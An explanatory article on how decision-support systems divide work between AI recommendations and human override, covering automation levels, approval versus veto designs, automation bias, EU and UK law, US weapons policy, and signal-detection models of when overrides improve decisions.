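# How human override and AI recommendations are divided in decision-support systems

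## What is divided between AI and people in a decision-support system

A decision-support system is a computer system that gathers or interprets information, or recommends actions, for a person who makes the decision. Radiologists use software that highlights suspect regions of a scan, judges use scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and naval officers use displays that sort radar tracks. The system does part of the work and the person does the rest, with some power to override the system by rejecting, changing or stopping what it proposes or does, or by acting when it proposes nothing. The value of that power depends heavily on how the designers divided the earlier work between the system and the person.

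Engineers long divided work between people and machines using a list Paul Fitts published in 1951 of what each does better. It assigned fast and forceful responses, repetitive work and deduction to machines, and the detection of faint sights and sounds, improvisation, long-term memory for large amounts of information, and judgment to people. Some of those entries are now outdated. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reviewed the field in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*. They note that machines now rival or beat people at some tasks that once seemed uniquely human, and they doubt that assigning each task entirely to one or the other still makes sense. In a control room, for instance, a computerised procedure can collect and evaluate plant readings while an operator oversees it. Because both work on the same task, describing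 how it is divided means breaking it into smaller parts.

### Four stages and ten levels

The usual division comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which distinguishes four kinds of work that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying out the action.

In an invented example, a coastal warning centre watches a strait with a power cable on the seabed. Radar, cameras and the identification signals that ships broadcast supply the positions of about forty vessels (acquiring). Software detects that one freighter's signal has stopped, projects its course and estimates that it will pass over the cable (analysing). A person or a system chooses whether to make a radio call, send a patrol boat or do nothing (selecting). The call then goes out or the boat leaves harbour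 (carrying out).

A designer can automate each stage partly or completely, independently of the others. The system's *degree of automation* depends on how many stages the machine performs and how completely it performs each. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge a proposed division first by its consequences for human performance, then by the machine's reliability and how serious bad outcomes would be, because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, an officer who no longer plots ships by hand does a different job and can fail at it in different ways.

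An older scheme, still widely used, has a single scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, set out ten steps from full human control to full computer control. In the shortened version later given by Parasuraman and colleagues, the steps are roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
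|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects to do so |
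| 10 | Decides and acts with no part for the person |

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, a 2012 report by advisers to the US Department of Defense, urged the department to abandon levels of autonomy. Its main objection was that a level describes the computer, when what matters is how the computer and operator work together. It also pointed out that a system performs many functions at once, some with a person closely involved and some without, so it can be at several levels simultaneously. For example, if the warning centre's software does all the watching but never proposes an action, the centre belongs at level 1 by the wording of the table, alongside a centre with binoculars and no computer.

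Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, raises a different objection, that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He puts the two on separate axes. An airbag is highly automated and allows almost no human control, since nobody could react in time. A surgical robot is also highly automated, but it gives the surgeon finer control than bare hands would. Shneiderman also quotes Sheridan's own later comment that the levels "have been taken more seriously than were expected".

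Some of this criticism, though not most of it, also applies to the four stages. Writing about the design of real operating environments, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with Kaber that models based on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. It seems safest to use the stages only to describe designs and to rely on experiments to predict performance.

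Single scales have returned with AI agents, programs that carry out long chains of actions on a user's behalf. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five roles to decide how strictly a company should govern its agents. These scales at least name the person's job. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for the approver role.

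### Approval and veto

For overrides, the most important line in the table is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 (*approval*), the system acts only if a person agrees, while at level 6 (*veto*), it acts unless a person stops it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe an approval requirement as a gate and a veto window as a switch. Without the person, a process that requires approval yields no decision, but one with a veto window runs as before. Baum and Laux regard this as a change in the kind of role the person has, although it is only one step on the ten-level scale.

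Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without looking still satisfies the definition of a gate. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person with a veto may protect better than such a reviewer. In their account, watching an output and deliberately letting it pass also has some value as a safeguard, because the person would have vetoed a defective output. This holds only if the person really would have caught the defect.

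In the warning centre, suppose the freighter is six nautical miles from the cable and travelling towards it at twelve knots. It will reach the cable in thirty minutes. The patrol boat needs twenty minutes to get there, so it must leave within ten minutes.

*AI flags only.* The freighter's track turns amber on the duty officer's screen, with a note that its signal is lost and it is heading toward a cable. The screen proposes no action, so the officer can still choose any response, including treating the flag as a false alarm. The officer has ten minutes to decide if a boat is needed, and longer if a radio call is enough. But the AI has already influenced the decision, because an officer busy with the amber track is unlikely to study the thirty-nine others that stayed grey.

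*AI recommends and a person approves.* The same track appears with an estimate, say a 70% chance that the ship will stop over the cable, and a recommendation to send the boat. The officer still has ten minutes to accept, edit or reject the recommendation, but now checks an answer instead of composing one. If another emergency takes up those ten minutes, the boat stays in harbour because the officer hasn't approved sending it.

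*AI acts unless vetoed.* The screen shows an order to the patrol boat and a ninety-second countdown, during which the officer can cancel the order. After that the boat leaves. The officer can still call it back, but the freighter's crew and anyone else with radar will have seen it go. With this arrangement, the boat leaves by default if the officer is distracted. The designers chose ninety seconds, but the countdown could run for most of the ten minutes without making the boat late, which would give the officer time to find out whether the machine was wrong.

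The sensors and the analysis could be identical in all three designs, and the approval and veto designs could even produce the same recommendation. But human inattention leads to missed threats when the system needs approval to launch, and to needless launches when it launches unless someone vetoes it. Which is worse depends on how much harm each mistake does.

### Watching the sea and watching the machine

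The software and the officer both "monitor", but in different ways. *Sensing* is the software collecting data about the world and flagging what may matter, while *supervision* is a person watching the software to notice when it is wrong. The idea of a human supervisor goes back to early automation research. Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* described the role as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically.

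*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates a task layer, where people and AI do the job, from an oversight layer, where people monitor the work and intervene. The EU's AI Act now requires human oversight for high-risk systems. In the paper's hospital example, an emergency doctor who reads a scan with the help of AI flags works in the task layer, and a senior radiologist who audits the resulting diagnoses works in the oversight layer.

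One person often has to do both, as when the duty officer must decide about the freighter while judging whether to believe the software on this occasion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the same overlap among users of AI agents, who hand over a task and then have to approve its steps. Baum and Laux see a risk in combining the roles, since people who take part in a process can lose the distance needed to criticise it. They also propose testing whether a check is independent by asking if the person could have reached the same judgment without the system. An officer who can look out of the window or telephone the harbour pilot has a much stronger basis for disagreeing than one whose whole picture of the strait comes from the software, whatever override options the screen offers.

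Some supervision takes place outside individual decisions. A manager might read a month of logs and lower the threshold for amber flags, or rule in advance that the system may never send a boat toward a foreign warship. These measures change the system's future behaviour but not a decision already on the screen. They may do more good than any veto, particularly where events move too fast for one.

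### Forms of override

The officer can override the decision on the screen in four ways. She can *reject* the recommendation and leave the boat in harbour, or *modify* it by sending the boat but ordering it to stand off a mile from the freighter. She can *stop* something already under way, by recalling the boat or switching off automatic dispatch for the night. She can also *act when no flag has appeared*, by calling up a grey track that looks wrong.

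Acting on silence is the hardest of these to do, because the other three begin with something on the screen. Without a prompt, the officer has to be watching the strait as well as the display. It is also the hardest to study, because the log records rejected recommendations but not an officer's failure to look at the grey track. A count of overrides will therefore miss both the threat and the failure to notice it.

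Gaube and colleagues say that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that action is necessary and have enough control to carry it out, so the override button alone is not enough in any of these cases. The ninety-second countdown gives the officer full control but perhaps too little time to understand whether action is necessary.

### Trusting too much and too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning from it, without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of AI advice in hiring, takes its formal definition of the bias from Mosier and colleagues, who distinguish two kinds of resulting error. A person makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not report it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine.

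*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment on prescribing software. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% compared with having no software, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a warning, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working without it. They apparently took the lack of a warning to mean the prescription was safe.

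*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency: rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* to describe forecasters who chose a human over a more accurate statistical model. Seeing the model perform made people more averse to it, even when they saw it beat the human, because they lost confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who made the same mistake. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by the same researchers, reported that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. The power to override a system can therefore affect whether people use it, even if their changes don't improve the results.

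Acceptance rates alone cannot distinguish these tendencies from good judgment. If the duty officer accepts 95 of 100 recommendations, that may be automation bias or the right response to an excellent system. To tell which, we need to know how often the system was right and whether the officer's five refusals were the cases where it was wrong.

### Why strategic decisions are harder to judge

That knowledge can be obtained for prescriptions. It is much scarcer for a *strategic decision*, meaning a consequential, rarely repeated choice whose outcome depends on how others respond and is known late or never. Deciding that a foreign freighter is preparing to cut the cable, and closing the strait to its country's ships, is a strategic decision, whereas sending a boat to look at a fishing vessel is routine. Other strategic decisions include whether a company enters a new market and how a government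 responds to a military alert.

The most obvious obstacle to judging officers' overrides is that serious disagreements with the machine are rare. Suppose officers are right 60% of the time when they overrule it. To distinguish that from a coin toss by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), an evaluator would need about 190 disagreements in which it later became clear who was right. A centre with four serious disagreements a year would take almost 50 years to collect that many, and the software, the officers and the shipping would all have changed long before then.

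Opponents make this harder because they react. A crew that learns which behaviour triggers a flag will avoid it, so the system's past accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy against them. Their reactions also make it unclear whether each decision was right. If the officer overrules the machine and sends the boat, and the freighter turns away, the boat may have deterred an attack or merely startled an innocent captain, since nobody can see what the freighter would have done otherwise.

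Finally, feedback may come too late to be linked to a particular decision. Damage to a cable can be discovered months later, with several ships suspected of causing it. In the meantime, people judge the override by what they can see, usually whether something bad happened soon after, even though a sound decision can turn out badly by luck.

Researchers have several ways to work around these obstacles, each with limitations. Laws and military directives state what people must be able to do, but not whether they do it. Researchers use mathematical models to calculate when an override should help, given assumptions about what information the person and the machine each have. In laboratory experiments, they can set the right answer beforehand and randomly assign people to designs, but the tasks are mostly short and repeated, with little at stake. Records from courts, hospitals and companies cover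 real decisions, but often do not show what the rejected option would have led to. War games add opponents and surprise, but the participants know it is a game. Case reports describe real events, but each covers only one, usually because something went wrong.

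## What laws, military policy and official guidance require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out what a person overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to do. The act classes many systems used in education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine as high-risk. The main duty falls on the *provider*, the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, either by building in safeguards or by specifying them for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system.

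### What an overseer must be able to do

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, requires the provider to enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system supplies information or recommendations for a person's decision;
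- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The list in Article 14 covers rejecting an output, changing it and stopping the system. It doesn't include acting when the system has issued no alert, although an overseer who monitors well might do so. It also lets designers choose between requiring human approval and allowing a human veto, so the warning centre could comply with either.

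The EU AI Act's wording on automation bias is weak. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, but people can know about a bias and still have it, and a provider might try to meet this requirement with a paragraph in the manual. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each person would miss 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 4% would get past both. If both people mistake the same resemblances for matches, up to 20% could. The act's explanatory recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to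 come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. EU or national law can also waive the rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. The act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect and postponed them. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation's stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready to assess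 compliance.

A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 ever applying. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

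### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the result.

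The word "solely" seems to let organizations avoid the rule easily by having an employee sign off on whatever the computer produces. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidance they adopted in 2018. Under that guidance, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which calculates the probability that a person will repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if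 a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in protection. Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, which had not refused the loan, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

Under the ruling, a score's legal status depends on how its recipients use it. The same software could produce decisions for one bank and advice for another whose staff weigh the score against other evidence. A high acceptance rate cannot show whether staff trust a system too much, but it may be enough to show that they draw strongly on the score. If they do, Article 22 applies even if the bank is right to follow the score.

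The EU may still change these rules. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an August 2026 summary by the law firm White & Case, notes that negotiations over GDPR amendments were continuing.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The act also loosened the underlying rule, so organisations may now take most significant decisions by machine alone if they tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter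 limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

The British test is whether a person took a real part in the decision, and the SCHUFA test is how strongly the decision depended on the score, so the two can produce different results. If a loan officer studies every file carefully but still follows the score in nearly every case, her involvement could well be meaningful under the British test, but the score might still count as a decision under EU law.

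### Weapons and nuclear use

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 text requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department's summary adds that weapons must have performed appropriately under realistic conditions, and that those who authorise or operate them must take care and follow the law of war.

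The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets conditions for developing and using such weapons. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand by choosing where and when to activate the weapon. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

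The 2023 directive doesn't guarantee that a human operator will be in the loop, although a department official said in June 2026 that under the directive one "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The 2023 text may no longer be current, because President Trump ordered the department to update it by early September. The memorandum containing that order makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for how the military uses AI, as Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

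Allied policies are similarly flexible. A comparison in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional education, quotes a British requirement for "context-appropriate human involvement" and a NATO principle of "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Whoever interprets "appropriate" can adapt it to the weapon and the situation. That may be sensible for a missile defence system with seconds to respond, but it also makes a breach hard to identify.

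American commitments on nuclear weapons have been more definite. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end their use. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is political and contains no definitions or means of verification. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would have forbidden the military to use AI to decide on nuclear use, but it had not reached a vote when NOTUS reported on it in June 2026.

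The word "informing" in the 2022 policy means that a person must take part in the critical steps that produce a warning, before the president decides whether to launch. The statement with China doesn't require this. A president who ordered a launch because software had wrongly reported incoming missiles would still be in control of the decision, so the launch would not break the statement.

International rules on autonomous weapons have not yet been written, but on 21 November 2026 governments meeting in Geneva agreed to open talks on them. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel left open whether the outcome would be legally binding. Most states favoured a binding agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

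### Systems that only recommend

Many of these texts address machines that act, and they differ in how far they also cover a machine that advises.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach a system that only recommends? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, if the system is high-risk |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies now | Yes, if others draw strongly on its output |
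| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Passed in 2025 | Yes, if no person is meaningfully involved |
| Directive 3000.09 | 2023 text; update ordered for September 2026 | Only as part of a weapon system |
| Nuclear Posture Review | Policy statement of 2022 | Yes, if it is critical to informing the president |
| US–China statement | Political statement of 2024 | No, only the decision itself |
| UN talks | No rules yet | Undecided; the talks concern autonomous weapons |

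A system used in one of the AI Act's listed fields is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for an assessment and doesn't materially influence the decision. This exception doesn't cover systems that profile people. Providers make the initial judgment about whether their own products qualify.

The gap is wider for strategic decisions. Suppose a navy runs the coastal warning centre and its software recommends closing the strait to a foreign country's ships. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, which would seem to leave out stand-alone analysis software, although such software reportedly helped American forces identify targets in Iran in 2026. The GDPR protects individuals, so it would not cover a decision about ships. The navy's own orders and the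 law of the sea would still apply, but no rule in the table would require that anyone be able to understand or question the recommendation.

### Whether the duties ask too much of people

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to override the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the research he reviews suggests that people mostly cannot do this reliably.

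Green also argues that requiring oversight that doesn't work may be worse than useless, because it makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use. It also moves blame from the agency that chose the algorithm to the employee who failed to catch its error. He would require the agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review this justification before the agency could adopt the system.

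A European regulator has since accepted much of the diagnosis. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, listed twelve false assumptions in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). Two concern the technology: that it will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Seven concern how people and machines interact:

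- automation does not influence human judgment;
- a decision is not automated if a person supervises the system;
- operators have the authority to decide;
- people and machines work better in combination;
- operators have adequate means to override;
- explanations of a system's output improve oversight;
- oversight can make up for a system's defects.

The last three are that operators know what to do, that they are able to do it, and that their intentions fit the role.

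In some of the TechDispatch's examples, working conditions and management limited human oversight more than psychology did. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to people on welfare, staff were supposed to review the notices but worked under targets that rewarded volume.

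The TechDispatch adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues: the means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override, and intentions that fit the role. Article 14 covers the means and the information, and Article 26 at least requires authority. Neither directly addresses intentions, or the targets and managers that shape them. This omission is serious because, according to the TechDispatch, Robodebt's staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override the system and lacked only the incentive.

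The Supervisor nevertheless wants to keep human oversight, as one safeguard among several and never as an excuse for deploying a defective system. It also recommends that deployers presume a system is making the decisions when operators rely heavily on its recommendations, and oversee it accordingly. This resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA, although the TechDispatch offers no legal interpretation.

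There are other reasons to keep oversight duties. Overseers who miss many errors still catch some, and whether that justifies the burden of oversight depends on the system. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, lists several roles for people besides catching errors, including taking responsibility, treating the people affected with dignity and slowing a process down. A rejected loan applicant may know something the score leaves out, such as a debt recorded against the wrong person, and needs someone with the power to act on it. Without a legal duty, an employer could also remove the override.

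These arguments don't resolve Green's worry about false reassurance, but they are compatible with his remedy. A law can require an override without counting its existence as evidence that the system is safe. The remaining disagreement is largely about what a regulator should accept as proof that oversight works.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests for Article 14, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight is effective. At the warning centre, an inspector with a checklist could confirm in an afternoon that the cancel button works, that the officers have attended their training and that the manual mentions automation bias. To find out whether the officers press the button at the right times, she would have to slip false recommendations among the real ones over many shifts and count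 how many they caught, though Article 14 doesn't specify how many would be enough.

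## Mathematical models of when an override helps

Mathematical models show when an override helps by combining how often the system is right, how many of its false recommendations people catch, how many sound ones they reject and how much harm each kind of mistake does. An inspector could measure how many false recommendations a warning centre's officers catch by slipping some into their queue, but would need the other quantities to judge whether the officers' overrides help.

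### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

Suppose the centre's software gives every ship a suspicion score. Hostile ships tend to score higher than harmless ones, but their scores overlap, so no cut-off separates the two groups perfectly. Signal detection theory describes such a system with two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. The *threshold* is the score above which the software raises an alert. A lower threshold means fewer misses (hostile ships that raise no alert) but more false alarms (harmless ships that do). Reducing both at once requires better sensors or better analysis.

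Suppose 10,000 ships pass in a year and 10 of them are hostile. The software detects 99% of hostile ships and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. On average, it will produce 9.9 true alerts and, because 9,990 ships are harmless, 99.9 false ones. Only about 9% of alerts are real, although the software classifies 99% of all ships correctly. This is because the *base rate*, the share of ships that are hostile, is low.

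The designers could raise the threshold until only 0.1% of harmless ships set off an alert. If the scores follow bell curves, the system would then detect about 94% of hostile ships. Each year the centre would get 9.4 true alerts and 10 false ones, so nearly half would be real, but it would miss 0.6 hostile ships instead of 0.1. Which threshold is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a hostile ship than to chase a harmless one. The original threshold is ideal only if a miss is 999 times as bad, while the stricter one suits a miss that is about 29 times as bad.

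An independent second opinion can also make alerts more reliable. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example with the same base rate, one case per thousand people. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If only one is consulted and flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%.

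### The override condition

A duty officer who reviews the software's output can be modelled as a second detector, whose task is to detect the software's mistakes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses human oversight as signal detection, with inaccurate or unfair outputs as the signal.

For a choice between two options, let *p* be the chance that the AI is right. Let *h* be the share of its wrong recommendations that the officer overturns, and *f* the share of its right ones that she overturns. Each good override avoids a loss L1, and each bad one causes a loss L2. Good overrides then save (1 − p) × h × L1 per recommendation on average, and bad ones cost p × f × L2. Overrides help when the saving is larger than the cost, which means:

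**h/f > [p/(1 − p)] × [L2/L1]**

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and the officer overturns half of its errors (h = 0.5) and 8% of its correct recommendations (f = 0.08). In 1,000 recommendations, she corrects 50 of the 100 errors but wrongly overturns 72 of the 900 correct answers, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87.8%. With equal losses, the ratio of h to f must exceed 9 for her overrides to help, and hers is 6.25.

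If the AI is right 99% of the time, the required ratio rises to 99. But if a good override avoids twenty times the loss that a bad one causes, the required ratio is 4.95, and the same officer meets it. Over 1,000 recommendations, she would fix 5 errors and overturn about 79 correct answers. Accuracy would drop from 99% to 91.6%, but total losses would fall by about a tenth, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would remove a useful override.

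Equivalently, the share of overrides that turn out to be right must exceed L2/(L1 + L2). This threshold is one half when the two losses are equal and about 5% when good overrides matter twenty times as much as bad ones. This form is easier to check because an evaluator needs outcomes only for the cases that the officer overrode.

An officer can improve her results without getting any better at telling good recommendations from bad. If the officer above kept the same sensitivity but demanded much stronger evidence before overruling the AI, she might overturn 19% of its errors (h) and 1.1% of its correct recommendations (f). Accuracy would then rise from 90% to 90.9%. Warnings about automation bias could instead lead her to demand less evidence, since general suspicion raises both h and f.

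The value of p also differs between alerts and silences. In the example of 10,000 ships, the software is right about 9% of its alerts and 99.999% of its silences. Suppose missing a hostile ship is 100 times as bad as chasing a harmless one. For her overrides to help, the officer then needs a ratio of about 10 when she dismisses alerts and about 989 when she pursues ships the software did not flag. To reach 989, she would probably need evidence from outside the system, such as a call from the harbour pilot.

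In practice, the ratio can be too low for overrides to help. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time, so with equal losses people needed a ratio of about 3.3 to match the AI alone. The pooled results imply that people overturned roughly 45% of wrong advice and 18% of right advice, a ratio of 2.5. These are averages, and in some datasets people with AI advice did beat the AI alone.

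### More than two options

Rejecting a wrong recommendation guarantees the right answer only when there are two options. With three or more, the officer may replace it with another wrong answer. Let *c* be the chance that her replacement is right when the AI was wrong. If all wrong answers are equally bad, the required ratio becomes [p/(1 − p)] × [L2/(c × L1)].

Suppose the centre has four possible responses: do nothing, make a radio call, send a boat or close the strait. If the AI is right 90% of the time and losses are equal, an officer who picks the right replacement half the time needs a ratio of 18 instead of 9. If she picks at random from the three remaining responses, she needs a ratio of 27.

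In practice, wrong answers aren't equally bad. An officer may be right that sending a patrol boat is the wrong response, and then do far more harm by closing the strait. So the average loss she avoids when she overturns a wrong recommendation should replace c × L1. If that average is zero or negative, her overrides can't help, however many errors she catches. This is a particular problem for strategic decisions, where the best response may be one that nobody has thought of.

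### Shared errors

An officer who sees only the AI's summary can notice that a recommendation doesn't follow from it, but she can't check whether the summary is true. Suppose that, according to the summary, the freighter switched off its signal, when in fact the centre's receiver failed. If the summary would have been the same either way, she can't distinguish this case from a sound one. For errors of this kind, h falls to f.

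The officer in the earlier example overturned half of the AI's errors and 8% of its correct recommendations. If 60% of the errors begin in the summary and the centre removes her access to the radar and camera images, she still catches half of the other errors but overturns those that begin in the summary only 8% of the time. Although her judgment is as good as before, her overall h falls to about 25%, her ratio from 6.25 to 3.1, and the accuracy of the final decisions from 87.8% to 85.3%.

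Asking for the person's opinion before showing the AI's can keep their errors separate. Berger and colleagues tested a method in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. If people are right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time and all errors are independent, this method gives the right answer in 92.8% of cases. Berger and colleagues simulated it using the answers in their ten datasets. It was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in every dataset, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, and needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

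But the tie-breakers' errors weren't independent of the AI's. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the tie-breaker sided with the AI 53% of the time. The tie-breakers could not have been following the AI, so presumably the same features of hard cases misled them both. Separating the judgments prevents people from copying the AI, but it can't remove mistakes that both would make on their own.

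A second AI may also share errors with the first. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a way to find some of these errors without knowing the right answers, by pairing each claim with its opposite. If two models each label both a claim and its opposite as true, they share at least one error. The method found some shared error in most of the model pairs tested. Choosing a checker from a different model family therefore doesn't establish that it is independent.

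People can also overestimate how much agreement with an AI tells them. If the officer and the AI both rely on the same radar track, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used independent sources. Amin and colleagues model a person who counts this shared evidence twice. They define the *overlap* as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

If the overlap is below one half, access to the AI always improves the person's decisions, which is called *augmentation*. Above one half, a weak AI makes them worse, because the harm from double-counting outweighs the benefit of the little new evidence the AI adds. For example, if the overlap is about two-thirds and the person's own evidence is as informative as what everyone knew beforehand, the AI starts to help once its evidence is about 68% as precise as the person's. Once it is about 110% as precise, the AI alone does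 better than the two together. *Synergy*, where the two together beat the better of them working alone, occurs only between those points. If the overlap is above 75%, there is no synergy at any level of AI ability.

A person who knew exactly how much their evidence overlapped with the AI's would never do worse with the AI than without it. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training AI to predict what people miss, and designing displays that separate new evidence from old. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models a related design, in which an algorithm selects which facts about a case to show the person. The warning centre's screen might show that a ship's reported position doesn't match its radar position. The officer would interpret the mismatch herself, but she would still depend on the software to choose the right facts.

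For strategic decisions, the overlap in evidence is probably high, since officials and their AI systems often use the same intelligence reports. It is also hard to measure, because doing so requires knowing which evidence each of them used.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

Letting whichever of the human and the AI is more confident decide can give less accurate decisions than relying on either alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, even assuming that both parties are *calibrated*, so that when either gives an event a 70% chance, it happens 70% of the time. Their result covers every fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, including averaging them. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, it will in some situations do worse than the less accurate of the two.

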